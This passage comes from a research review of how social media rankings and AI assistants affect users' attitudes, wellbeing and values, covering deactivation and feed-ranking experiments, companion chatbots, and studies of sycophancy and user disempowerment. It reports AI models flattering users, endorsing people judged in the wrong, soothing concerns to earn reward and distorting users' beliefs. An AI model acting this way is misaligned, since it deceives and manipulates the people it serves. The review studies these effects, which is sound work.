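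Their other limits cover some of what the budget misses. The system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, increase conflict between their short-term wants and their values, or narrow their options when it is unsure what they want. The person should also endorse the outcome at the end. This last condition alone would allow Bob's conversion, since the converted Bob endorses it, so it needs to be combined with the budget and the limit on false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the distances and how large the budget should be, and a company that decided both for itself could permit almost anything.

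### Past and future selves

An assistant can also affect people by keeping them as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In their model, every user has an assistant that keeps a running estimate *M* of the user's values *V*:

*M*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *λ*)*M*(*t*) + *λV*(*t*)

The estimate is a weighted average of the user's present and past selves, with less weight on older ones. If *λ* is 0.1, about half the weight falls on the last seven steps. The assistant's behaviour pulls the user towards this estimate with strength *α*, while experience pulls the user with strength *w* towards the values that suit current social conditions. If those conditions change steadily, a user considered alone ends up behind them by

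number of steps behind = (*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*)

With *λ* at 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, a user whose assistant has no pull is 20 steps behind. A pull of 0.1 doubles this to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 makes it 120. Updating the estimate faster, with *λ* at 0.5, reduces the lag at a pull of 0.1 to 24 steps.

In simulations of a sudden and extreme social change, people soon adapted if their assistants influenced them only weakly. People whose assistants influenced them strongly stayed badly adapted and kept using the assistants, because each user still found their assistant's picture of them accurate. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap" and add that sycophancy would make it harder to escape.

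Tomašev and colleagues assume in their model that the best values are whichever ones suit society at the time, so resisting change always has a downside. Someone who held out while their society turned cruel would count as badly adapted, though the researchers note that resistance can be morally necessary. Their results are therefore good evidence that anchoring slows change in such a model, but don't show that slower change is worse.

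In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice follows a weighted combination of what a person's past, present and future selves value. To apply this to Bob, a designer would have to decide whether the converted Bob counts even if the system never creates him. If he does, showing conspiracy content loses 110 points per step by the original Bob's ratings and gains 200 by the converted Bob's. Conversion is then the better choice unless the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. The calculation also assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are comparable, an assumption ParetoUD was designed to avoid.

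Parfit thought that an earlier self could sometimes bind a later one. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, the young man signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later begs her to. In middle age, he does ask her to revoke it. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

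Alice made a similar request when she told her assistant to refuse fast food. But her assistant soothed away her concern for her health and earned reward by doing so, while the Russian's wife did nothing to weaken his ideals. The assistant's influence is a good reason to give Alice's later approval less weight. Her first request still shouldn't necessarily bind her for life, since she might also have changed her mind after talking to a doctor.

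In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes the difficulty of choosing whether to have an experience that teaches people something they could not have learned in any other way and also changes what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. People can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and afterwards they judge it with preferences that parenthood has helped to form.

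This limits what consent can do. Film classifications work because viewers already know roughly how screen violence affects them. Someone who has never had a close relationship with an AI companion may not know how it would affect them, and may judge the relationship a year later by standards it has changed. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to warn of the opposite risk, that an assistant which holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that would change those values for good reasons. Paul suggests that people can choose a transformative experience because they want to find out who they will become. The lonely man could choose a companion for that reason, but only if he knew it might change what he wants from other people.

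## Whether social media feeds change attitudes and wellbeing

To find out how much social media feeds change people, researchers have paid users to leave Facebook and Instagram, switched ranking on and off, and moved particular kinds of posts up or down. Commentators often conflate three claims when discussing the results: that leaving a platform makes people better off, that its ranking causes the harm, and that ranking has a lasting effect on what people think or want.

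Evidence for one of these claims can be weak evidence for the others. A woman who feels calmer after deleting an app has given up its notifications, advertisements and her friends' photographs as well as its ranking, so her experience doesn't show that a better ranking would have helped. A ranking that makes someone angry one evening may also have no effect on them a month later.

| Experiment | Does leaving help? | Does ranking cause harm? | Does ranking have lasting effects? |
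|---|---|---|---|
| Pay people to leave | Yes, for people who leave alone | Cannot test | Cannot test |
| Replace a ranked feed with a chronological one | Cannot test | Only harm that fades once the ranking stops | A lasting effect would look like no effect |
| Replace a chronological feed with a ranked one | Cannot test | Yes, for the people who switch | Only if researchers later switch it off and follow up |
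| Move some kinds of post up or down | Cannot test | Shows what a different ranking would change | Only with a follow-up after the feed returns to normal |

### Paying people to leave

Researchers report most of these effects in standard deviations, which measure how much people differ from one another. If answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. An improvement of one standard deviation would take someone from the middle of the group to above 84% of it. An improvement of 0.1 would take them above 54%, and 0.05 would take them above 52%.

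Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2019). They kept the 61% who would accept less than $102 and paid a random group of them $102 to deactivate. This freed an hour a day on average. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other social media.

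Those who left scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing. They also scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on news knowledge and 0.16 lower on an overall index of political polarisation. The clear change in polarisation was mostly in their views on policy. Affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike political opponents relative to their feelings towards their own side, did not fall significantly.

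The study also found a conflict between how much people valued Facebook and how they felt without it. The median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks. About 80% of those who gave it up agreed that doing so had been good for them, yet they still asked for fairly large sums to stay away for another four weeks. A defender of revealed preference can cite these sums as evidence that Facebook benefits its users, while a hedonist can cite the wellbeing index as evidence that it does not. Allcott and colleagues do not decide between these views.

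In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale before the 2020 US presidential election. They worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. They studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27% earned $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest earned $25 for staying off for only the first week. The results therefore measure the effect of five extra weeks away. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

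Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for people who left Instagram. After adjusting for the number of outcomes they tested, the researchers found that the Instagram result missed the threshold they had set in advance. The average of the two effects is roughly equivalent to 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations on average.

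Tracking software on some participants' phones recorded which apps they used instead. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only nine minutes. People who left Instagram moved all of the time they saved to other apps. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with apps such as TikTok and YouTube, and doesn't show how people would feel if they spent that time off their phones.

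These experiments are good evidence that leaving Facebook for a few weeks makes adults slightly happier, at least around an election. However, participants knew they had left, which may have influenced their answers, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study. Each person also left while their friends stayed. A group of friends who left together might miss out on less, because they could make other arrangements, or on more, because nobody would be left to organise anything.

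A benefit from leaving a platform also doesn't show that its ranking of posts was at fault. A study cited by Allcott and colleagues compared American colleges that gained access to Facebook at different times in 2004 and 2005. Facebook's arrival lowered students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no news feed then, so the ranking of posts cannot explain the decline.

### Switching the ranking off and on

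During the 2020 election, academics and Meta also ran experiments on people who stayed on the platforms. They gave some users of Facebook and Instagram chronological feeds instead of ranked ones. In other experiments they removed reshared posts, showed people less from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. The chronological feed changed how much political content people saw and led them to use the platforms less.

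Those experiments ran for about three months. Meta had special measures against misinformation in place before the election, as *Opinion dynamics* (2025) points out, so its ranked feed may have been milder than usual. Most users had also been reading ranked feeds for years. If the ranking had already changed their views, or led them to follow accounts that kept changing them, a few months without it might make no difference.

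Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this by turning ranking on for some users and off for others. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, between people who switched feeds and people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

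| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the increases in engagement and conservative views were statistically significant. For example, people whose feed ranking was switched on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching the ranking off did not move people back to the left, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a leftward shift as large as the rightward shift from switching it on.

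The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's ranked feed showed users more conservative posts than the chronological feed (17% against 15%) and far fewer posts from news organisations (11% against 27%). People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who switched the ranking off kept following the accounts they already followed.

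This is a good reason not to treat Meta's results as proof that ranking has no political effect. But the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than everyone else. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for those differences but not for any in personality. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. The shift also reflects what X's ranking promoted in 2023, and another platform's ranking might move people in a different direction or not at all.

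A company that monitored only its users' wellbeing would not have noticed this shift. A hedonist might see nothing wrong with it, since people felt no worse. The experiment didn't test whether the feed gave people reasons to change their minds or just showed them one side more often, which matters to those who care most about users' own judgement.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of only one kind of content, whereas switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American users of X, who installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feeds as they opened them. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other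 party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of what people saw.

Some participants used an ordinary feed for three days, and then the extension pushed these posts far down their feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, other participants saw more of these posts for a week. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

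| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to the targeted posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the week | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise. The 2.1-degree increase could plausibly be as small as 0.2 degrees or as large as 4.1. This imprecision may be why adding about 11 hostile posts a day seemed to have as large an effect as demoting 85. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

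The experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that X's own ranking had made them more hostile than another feed would have. The targeted posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts. But political posts in general got more engagement than nonpolitical ones, so a ranking that rewards engagement probably promotes political posts, including hostile ones. The audit by Milli and colleagues, described earlier, found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in a chronological one.

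Researchers can build their own feed rankings on Bluesky. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,000 American partisans one of three Bluesky feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement-based feeds of large platforms, and another was chronological. The third reduced the influence of extreme political users, partly by limiting people who post very often.

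Before the election, the engagement feed contained 5% more content about group conflict, morality and emotion than the chronological feed. After the election, it contained 23% more, and its users perceived more dislike between the parties and enjoyed Bluesky less. The feed that limited extreme users gave people a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable in political discussion, and they enjoyed Bluesky at least as much as before. But this feed did not significantly reduce animosity, and neither feed detectably changed how extreme people's own opinions were.

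The fall in enjoyment is evidence against the idea that engagement shows what people like. However, the researchers tested only an imitation of an engagement-based feed, and a large company might have built a more enjoyable one.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested five rankings for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose alternative rankings, had a panel of experts judge the entries, and tested three of them along with two of their own. A browser extension altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time.

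- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced some political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
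- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news organisations of varied political leanings, matched to each person's interests.

The team contacted more than 250,000 people, and 17,095 installed the extension. The analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Of these, 3,739 answered the last survey, in January 2025. People dropped out of the control group at about the same rate as the other groups.

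The table gives effects on attitudes and experience in standard deviations, and effects on use in minutes per day. Bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarisation | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
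| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five combined | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations overall. As part of this, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other, which averaged 40 degrees, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 degrees, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other side. In the Challenge, part of the change came from people feeling cooler towards their own side.

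The team tested ten main outcomes, and the fall in polarisation is close enough to the significance threshold that it could be a fluke. The effect was in the same direction for all five rankings, which is some reassurance, but less than it seems because the team compared them all with the same control group.

The evidence that people's experience got worse is stronger. Participants reported whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had something affect them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the decline. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about political opponents may simply be depressing, and notes that it did little user testing of the rankings.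 The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without a significant decline in people's experience. If a platform did have to choose between less polarisation and a more pleasant feed, its users and the wider public might disagree about which to choose.

Wellbeing, measured with the WHO-5 questionnaire, did not change. The effect was −0.003, with a margin of error of about ±0.04. The rankings probably did less for wellbeing than leaving Facebook did in the 2020 experiment, although participants in the two studies answered different questions. These results don't show that ranking is irrelevant to wellbeing, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce hostility between parties and none were designed to help people sleep or see their friends. The extension also worked only on computers, where participants spent about six minutes a day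 on Facebook, three on X and two on Reddit.

Time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and about 11% on Reddit, but rose by about 11% on X. The team can't explain the difference. The result for X suggests that its existing ranking didn't hold people's attention as well as possible, so a less divisive feed need not always reduce use. On Facebook, though, most of these rankings did reduce it.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone. The ranking would then reach people's phones, users who became less hostile might share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might change what they post to be seen. These expectations are reasonable, but an experiment on scattered individuals cannot test them. Some people would also look for ways to exploit the new ranking.

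### How long the changes last

The effects in the Challenge are unlikely to be a brief reaction to a new feed, because six months is long enough for the novelty to wear off. But people answered the last survey while the new rankings were still running. To find out whether any changes in attitude lasted, the team would have had to restore the original feeds and survey people again some months later. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after their experiment ended and found that participants' feelings about the other party still differed, but their general levels of anger and sadness did not.

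Gauthier and colleagues found that people tend to keep following the accounts a ranked feed leads them to, so even temporary use of the feed could have lasting effects. After switching people to the ranked feed, they did not return them to a chronological one and measure their opinions again, so the evidence that the opinions last is indirect.

The 2018 deactivation study provides the clearest evidence of a lasting change. Several weeks after it ended, people who had left Facebook were using its mobile app 22% less than the control group, and 5% still had not reactivated their accounts after nine weeks. Four weeks away also reduced the payment they asked for to stay off Facebook by up to 14%. They may have lost a habit, as Becker and Murphy's theory would predict, or discovered that they liked life without Facebook more than they had expected. Either way, what they wanted depended partly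 on what they had recently been using, so their earlier use is a less reliable guide to what they would choose after trying the alternative. However, the study measured the effects of leaving a platform, not of changing how it ranks posts.

None of these experiments tested whether a commercial recommender gets more engagement by changing its users, as it could in Carroll and colleagues' models. X's ranking raised engagement and changed opinions, but it may have raised engagement by finding more entertaining posts.

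### The dispute over teenagers

Young people's mental health has worsened in the United States since social media and smartphones became common. Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among people aged 18 to 24 rose by 0.37 standard deviations. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2023 that social media is a major cause of mental illness in teenage girls, and Jean Twenge has also linked the decline to these technologies. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, questioned this explanation in *Nature* in 2024.

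Much of the evidence in this dispute is correlational. Teenagers who use social media heavily may be unhappier because of it, or they may turn to it because they are unhappy. Allcott and colleagues applied correlational methods to their own data from 2020 and compared the results with those of the experiment. The correlational results were wrong by unpredictable amounts and sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

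The experiment offers some support for Haidt's concern. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the estimates for older women and for men were less than half as large. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference could be due to chance. For all Instagram users aged 18 to 24, the benefit of leaving was about 17% as large as the decline since 2008. That does not mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because leaving one app for five weeks is very different from growing up in a world where everyone uses it.

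The experiment also included only adults, as did Piccardi and colleagues' study and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. These studies cannot show how feeds affect a 13-year-old girl, who may be more sensitive to comparison with her classmates and has less freedom to leave a platform they all use.

Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University who has worked with suicidal teenagers in hospital, takes a position between the two sides. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), written after juries had found against Meta and YouTube, quotes Nesi, who thinks a small number of people cannot stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for them, but not for the vast majority of young users. Techdirt uses this to argue against blanket bans, which would also cut off young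 people whom social media helps. Nesi adds that keeping the word "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms responsible.

If Nesi is right, average effects will understate the problem. Suppose a feed lowers wellbeing by 0.6 standard deviations, a severe harm, for 5% of teenagers and doesn't affect the rest. Average wellbeing falls by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the feed also raises wellbeing by 0.3 for another 10%, perhaps because they are isolated and find friends there, the average effect is zero, even though a million out of 20 million teenagers would be seriously worse off.

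Researchers can look for such a minority by comparing subgroups, but most of the subgroups are too broad. Allcott and colleagues split their 2020 sample at the median of how people had been feeling and found no significant difference between the halves in how much they gained from leaving. If the harmed 5% were all in the half that had been feeling worse, they would make up a tenth of it, and the average effect there would be only 0.06. Given the precision of the Facebook results, the study would have had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of that size. The smaller 2018 study did find larger benefits for people who had been feeling worse.

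These studies may also have missed the people most at risk. The 2018 study excluded anyone who wanted $102 or more to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the 2020 study took only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Someone who feels unable to stop would probably ask for more, or never answer the advertisement. To study such people, researchers would have to identify them beforehand, for example through clinics, and offer them something other than money for quitting, such as a feed that has no autoplay or stops at midnight.

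## Whether AI assistants leave their users better off

Whether an assistant appears to help its users depends partly on what researchers compare it with. A companion app might do more for a lonely man than an evening of word games but less than an evening with a colleague. Many researchers have compared one kind of conversation with an AI to another, which can show which kind of assistant is better for people but not whether they would be better off without one.

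### Advice about health, work and relationships

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. In eight of the nine randomly assigned conditions, participants discussed a problem of their own on that topic. These conditions varied in how much the researchers' instructions stressed safety and concrete action, and in whether the model had personal details about the user. In the ninth condition, the control, participants discussed their hobbies.

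Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Among those with very severe problems, 62% followed the advice.

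The advice did not leave people feeling better than a chat about hobbies. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, this score was 0.09 lower for people who had discussed a problem than for those who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because problems are less pleasant to think about. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed advice did feel better than people who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been readier to make changes in their lives.

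The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so both kinds of conversation might have helped, or neither. A follow-up after three weeks would also miss later benefits, such as a better job a year later. The researchers had another model block harmful replies, which 22 participants would otherwise have seen, so the advice was safer than usual. The trial is good evidence that one conversation can affect what people do without much affecting how they feel over the next few weeks. A company that judged its assistant by whether people took its advice would have counted the trial as a success.

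### Varying the dose of friendliness

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows a personal interest in the user.

A neural network processes text as long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. A multiplier of 1 made the model very warm, 0 left it unchanged and −1 made it cold and formal. Users can override written instructions more easily than a change like this. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as theirs was at a multiplier of 0.28.

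The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. Ratings are out of 100, and health scores are in standard deviations.

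| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 |
| Social health | +0.04 (not significant) |

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. Here, the relationship-seeking models became less appealing while people's sadness at the end of conversations grew. People also felt less understood over the weeks. But the sadness grew mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and people can be sad about losing something that is good for them.

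The health scores cast doubt on whether it was good for them. Emotional health combined the WHO-5 with questions about depression and anxiety, and social health combined scales of loneliness and social contact. The estimate for emotional health rules out a benefit as large as the 0.060 that people gained by leaving Facebook. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters also had slightly worse emotional health (−0.06) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect a missed opportunity more than a harm, because the people who discussed emotional matters did about as well as people who had talked to the model only once. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people between the four-week and single-conversation trials.

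They also found that 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking accounts for few of these cases. The pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who used a relationship-seeking model than among those who used a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who also had emotional conversations, the difference was about nine points. The pattern means only that ratings of wanting rose while ratings of liking fell, and is not a diagnosis of dependence.

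Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5, which is close to where Kirk and colleagues place current models, and the warmest version put people off. A developer who collected ratings after one conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy a friendly model a month later.

Using a relationship-seeking model for a month increased people's intention to seek AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect. This is more direct evidence that a system can increase demand for itself than any of the feed experiments provide. But the researchers chose how strongly the model sought a relationship, so the trial cannot show whether commercial training makes assistants behave this way to increase use.

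### Companions and loneliness

Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users had a stronger desire for company and support (about 1.9 on a five-point scale, against 1.5), but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

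This is weak evidence that companions have no effect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a study with groups of about 77 people can reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over seven times the benefit of leaving Facebook. People who thought of Replika as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships, but they scored no differently on a separate measure of social health. Users may therefore misjudge how a companion affects their social lives.

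Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, reached a more worrying conclusion. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing. Each standard deviation of additional use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of additional time with others was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher wellbeing. Multiplying these figures suggests that, through less time with others, each standard deviation of additional use was associated with about 0.02 standard deviations lower wellbeing.

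The link may not be causal, because nobody assigned these people to use the chatbots more or less. A divorce during the year, for example, could lead a user to talk to a chatbot more, see fewer people and feel worse. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, which helps if heavy users were already unhappy then, but not if something changed between the surveys. They also measured current use, time with other people and current wellbeing in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Use at the first survey did not directly predict wellbeing at the second once they adjusted for current use.

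The 63% dropout rate is a further problem. Most of those who dropped out had left the website where the researchers recruited them, and those who returned had been less happy and lighter users at the start than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but others may remain.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial is better evidence of cause because it used random assignment. However, its participants were recruited for a study and used a companion for ten minutes a day, while many real users sought one out and have talked to it for more than a year. A small harm that builds up slowly would not show up in the trial, but it could produce results much like those Zhang and colleagues found.

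Other experiments have found that AI companions help, at least for a while. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than daily texting with an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly first, which may have given them an advantage. If the result holds up, the lonely man would do better texting a person, though that person may not be available every night.

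### An app that sends students to other people

The clearest benefit comes from Flourish, an app with a different purpose: its designers wanted it to encourage contact with other people. In autumn 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges either to use the app for six weeks or to wait for it (*AI for Proactive Mental Health*, 2026). Its chatbot asks how the student feels, talks for a few minutes and suggests something to do, such as paying someone a compliment or going for a walk. Students used it on about three and a half days a week.

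After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Their scores on a broad measure of flourishing stayed about the same, while the control group's fell slightly. The app did not detectably change negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

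An effect of 0.33 exceeds the average for psychological treatments, which is surprising for an app that students used for 5 to 20 minutes a week. The control group had nothing new to do, so some of the gain could come from students expecting to feel better. Several of the other results were barely statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. However, colleagues without such ties led the data collection.

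Cachia and colleagues compared Flourish with no app, whereas Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one chatbot with another. If warm and cold chatbots had been equally helpful, Kirk and colleagues would have found no difference between them. The two studies therefore don't show that Flourish helped because it sent students to other people while the relationship-seeking models kept people talking. A fairer test would give some students Flourish and others an ordinary chatbot. It would also help to show whether the wellbeing mode that Anderson and colleagues propose is worth building.

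### What flattery does to a quarrel

Sycophancy extends beyond the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

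Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. The table compares those who received endorsement with those who received criticism.

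| | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. These judgements did not depend on whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or on whether people were told it came from an AI or a human. Labelling the adviser as an AI would therefore probably not protect them.

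Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the two experiments where the reply came only from an AI, they were also 13% more likely to want to use the endorsing AI again. This counts against treating return visits as evidence of value, since people were more eager to return to the assistant that had made them less willing to apologise.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism, without a neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some participants in the live chats may also have been right about their own conflicts, in which case agreeing with them was not sycophantic and an apology might have been a mistake. The results for imagined conflicts avoid this problem because outsiders had already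 judged who was at fault. All three experiments measured people's intentions straight after they read or chatted, not what they did later.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five further studies with 3,075 people. One followed people over time and included neutral and challenging assistants as well as a group with no AI. The paper raises the concern that people used to constant agreement may find friendships in general harder work, because friends disagree, get tired and have problems of their own.

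### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments can't easily show how often people have such conversations when nobody is paying them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to look for "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors are at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

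| Kind | What may happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude agrees that ordinary events prove the user is under surveillance |
| Value judgement distortion | The user adopts a moral judgement that is not their own | Claude declares a partner "toxic" and the user accepts the verdict |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user sends a message Claude wrote and regrets it |

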